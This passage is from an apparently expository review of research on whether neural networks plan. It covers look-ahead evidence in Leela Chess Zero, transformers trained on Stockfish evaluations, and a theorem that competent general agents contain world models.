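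None of these results shows the network computing the successor of a successor, or comparing the places it might reach. The represented successors may instead help the network locate the taxi at the following token, since the candidate locations would be ready whichever turn comes next.

The shortest-paths model nearly always finds the shortest route, but it usually fails to recover from a legal detour. A model that searched a usable map could recover, so these results fit choices learned in advance, although they could also come from a search that works only on familiar routes.

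### Looking ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The most direct evidence of look-ahead inside a network comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single run. Unlike Othello-GPT, this network receives the board, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the position from a record of moves. It learned to match the moves that an earlier version of the engine favoured after searching.

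The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 64 positions, one for each square. Attention can carry information between any two squares. Researchers can therefore test whether the network stores information about a future move on the square where the piece would land.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning first move and a listed best line for both players. They counted each player's turn as a separate move, so the third move is the first player's second turn. They kept a puzzle only if the large network gave each of the winning side's moves at least 50% probability, a much smaller Leela network gave each of those moves no more than 10%, and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles passed. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook on h4.

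The filters select difficult positions that the network solves and in which the reply is obvious, so the results are weak evidence of how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a second position with one small change, such as an extra pawn, chosen to make the large network reject the winning move while hardly affecting the small network. Using a method called *activation patching*, they then ran the large network on the original position but replaced its activations for one square at one layer with those from the changed position. If the choice of move depends on information stored there, the winning move should become less probable.

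At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the winning first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55. In the example, the decision to put a knight on g6 would depend heavily on what the network stores about h4.

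One attention head in layer 12 often carries this information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. Jenner and colleagues set the single attention weight linking those two squares to zero and left about 1.5 million others unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

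They also found 78 heads whose attention follows the way knights, bishops or rooks move. In puzzles with more than three moves, they stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the square where it would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This resembles part of an update rule, since the network seems to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached.

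A probe identified the third move's landing square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe of a network with random weights. The patching and attention results are stronger evidence because they show that the stored information affects the first move.

A learned pattern might still produce all these results. A network could recognise that a knight sacrifice on g6 wins when a rook can reach h4, which would require information from both squares. Most of the effects are also weaker when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, and the single attention weight then matters less than the head's other weights combined. The reply lands on the same square, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles.

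### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. A probe could also predict the seventh move's square better than chance, but not accurately.

The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The layer-12 head mattered most when the first two moves landed on the same square and the third landed elsewhere, especially if the line ended in checkmate. When all three squares differed, no single head had a strong effect. But the layer-12 head seemed to respond to the same pattern of landing squares later in a line, so the network may use one mechanism at several depths. That would be closer to a repeated process than a separate rule for each depth. The response later in the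 line could also mean that one learned pattern applies at several places on the board.

Cruz also selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. Disrupting the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. This would happen if the network compares lines, but also if it scores moves separately, because the probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score raises the share of the others. The experiment shows that information from two lines can affect the choice, but not that the network searches through alternatives in general. Cruz accepts that the methods can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

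Looking ahead along one line is only part of search. A chess program must also find the opponent's best reply to each candidate move, since a sacrifice that wins against one reply may lose against another. Neither study found that a reply landing on its own square had a strong direct effect on the first move, although Cruz's probes recovered some information about replies. The puzzles may hide this part of the computation, because Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles with obvious replies. They also say they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is what they mean by search.

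A general search can spend more steps on a difficult position, while this network runs the same 15 layers on every position. It might still examine several lines of play in parallel, but its depth limits how many steps can build on earlier ones. The evidence so far shows look-ahead in selected positions, but not which lines the network examines or what determines where it stops.

### Finding the winning move and playing another

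Even successful look-ahead may not determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined the same network's provisional choice after every layer by removing what the later layers would add. In many puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, the network ranked the right move first at a middle layer but not in the final output. Using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

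The network showed signs of look-ahead in both solved and forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues argue that the later layers override the result because they are biased toward safe moves. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces the winning move with a quiet one.

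In a test of this explanation, changing the activations so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same edit but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

With the edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit seems to do more than uncover answers the network had already found. It may make the network more likely to sacrifice, which helps in puzzles but is often a mistake in ordinary games. The experiment supports the claim that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but the recovery rate probably overstates how many occur because that preference overrides look-ahead.

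The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network chose. A program that made both moves on a board and compared the ratings would usually choose correctly. This would be a one-move search, and all its parts are available, but the network's move output doesn't reliably make the comparison.

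Sandmann and colleagues also tested these puzzles with the search that supplies Leela's training targets. On average, the search gave the winning move 93.1% of the weight, so the training objective would have rewarded the right answer if these positions had occurred in training. With enough search, the full engine solves the forgotten puzzles.

### Strong chess without explicit search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess using what it learned in training. They used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers to predict the estimate from the board and the move. To play, a program lists the legal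 moves, uses the network to rate each one, and picks the move with the highest rating.

The largest network has 16 layers and 270 million parameters. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It found the complete solution to 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that supplied the estimates. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorising positions can't explain the result.

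In this case, most of the search took place before the network played. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper from the Leela team, describes the method as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. The network's user doesn't need successor positions, because the training labels already reflect what Stockfish found in them.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that rates positions instead of moves. To choose a move, a program computes the position after each legal move and has the network rate it. This is a one-move search in which the program supplies the rules of chess. In their smaller experiments, this version solved 77.5% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the version that rates moves. They attribute most of this difference to the larger training set for rating moves, so it isn't evidence that computing the next positions is harmful.

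Because the network does not search explicitly, it may give several winning moves the same rating and switch between plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%. The playing strength against humans therefore includes a little help from a search program.

These results show that a program can play strongly without searching at each move, but they don't rule out look-ahead within the network itself. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network resembles Leela in architecture and strength, so it may have learned similar look-ahead. Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen. The deeper networks may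 use the extra layers to look ahead, but they may equally use them to recognise more complicated patterns.

### Whether competent agents must have a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that seems at first to support the necessity argument. The theorem is about agents that can pursue many different goals. A goal may have several stages to complete in order, and may offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the largest number of stages in any alternative.

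Let *P* be the probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. Suppose an agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth *n* is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that one can calculate an estimate *P̂* from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if *P* is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and *n* is 51, the error is at most about 0.105. Raising *n* to 501 lowers the limit to about 0.033.

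The method offers the agent goals with two incompatible alternatives. A competent agent tends to choose the one more likely to succeed, so its choice gives information about the probabilities. Enough suitable choices can narrow down the probability of a single transition.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions.
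- Every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent observes the full state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- The agent is competent at a sufficiently varied set of goals with more than one stage.

The last assumption is essential. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for goals about the immediate next state even when its choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

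The theorem doesn't show that an agent searches. A huge table with the right action for every state, history and goal would satisfy its assumptions, and one could recover the transitions from the table even though it never computes a successor state. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Encoding a world model in this sense is also a weaker condition than the definition used for networks here, which requires an internal representation that helps produce the output.

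The theorem therefore supports the claim that an agent that performs well enough on many multi-stage goals must contain the information a search would need, even if it doesn't search. The separate claim that search needs a model of consequences follows from what search is, without the theorem.

The proof doesn't cover the networks discussed here either. In Othello and chess, play can't return to every earlier position, because discs stay on the board and captured chess pieces don't come back. The chess networks also have only one general goal, to play well. The taxi models accept many destinations, but only one at a time, not a sequence of destinations or a choice between them.

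On a street map, each turn has only one possible result, so *P* is either 0 or 1 and the error limit is zero. But an agent that always makes the same choices there will either always achieve a given goal or never achieve it. Any δ below 1 therefore means that the agent never fails at an achievable goal, and none of the taxi models is that reliable.

In practice, an agent may not need to be perfectly competent for its transitions to be recovered. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but a simpler version of the method still recovered the transitions with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√*n*. Testing a taxi model this way would require training it on instructions such as "visit one intersection and then another, or go to a third".

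Sequence models also differ from these agents in what they observe. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that receive only their own history, with no explicit task label. Any information about the world must then be in the agent's memory of that history. Othello-GPT similarly receives only a history of moves, but it has no goal to pursue.
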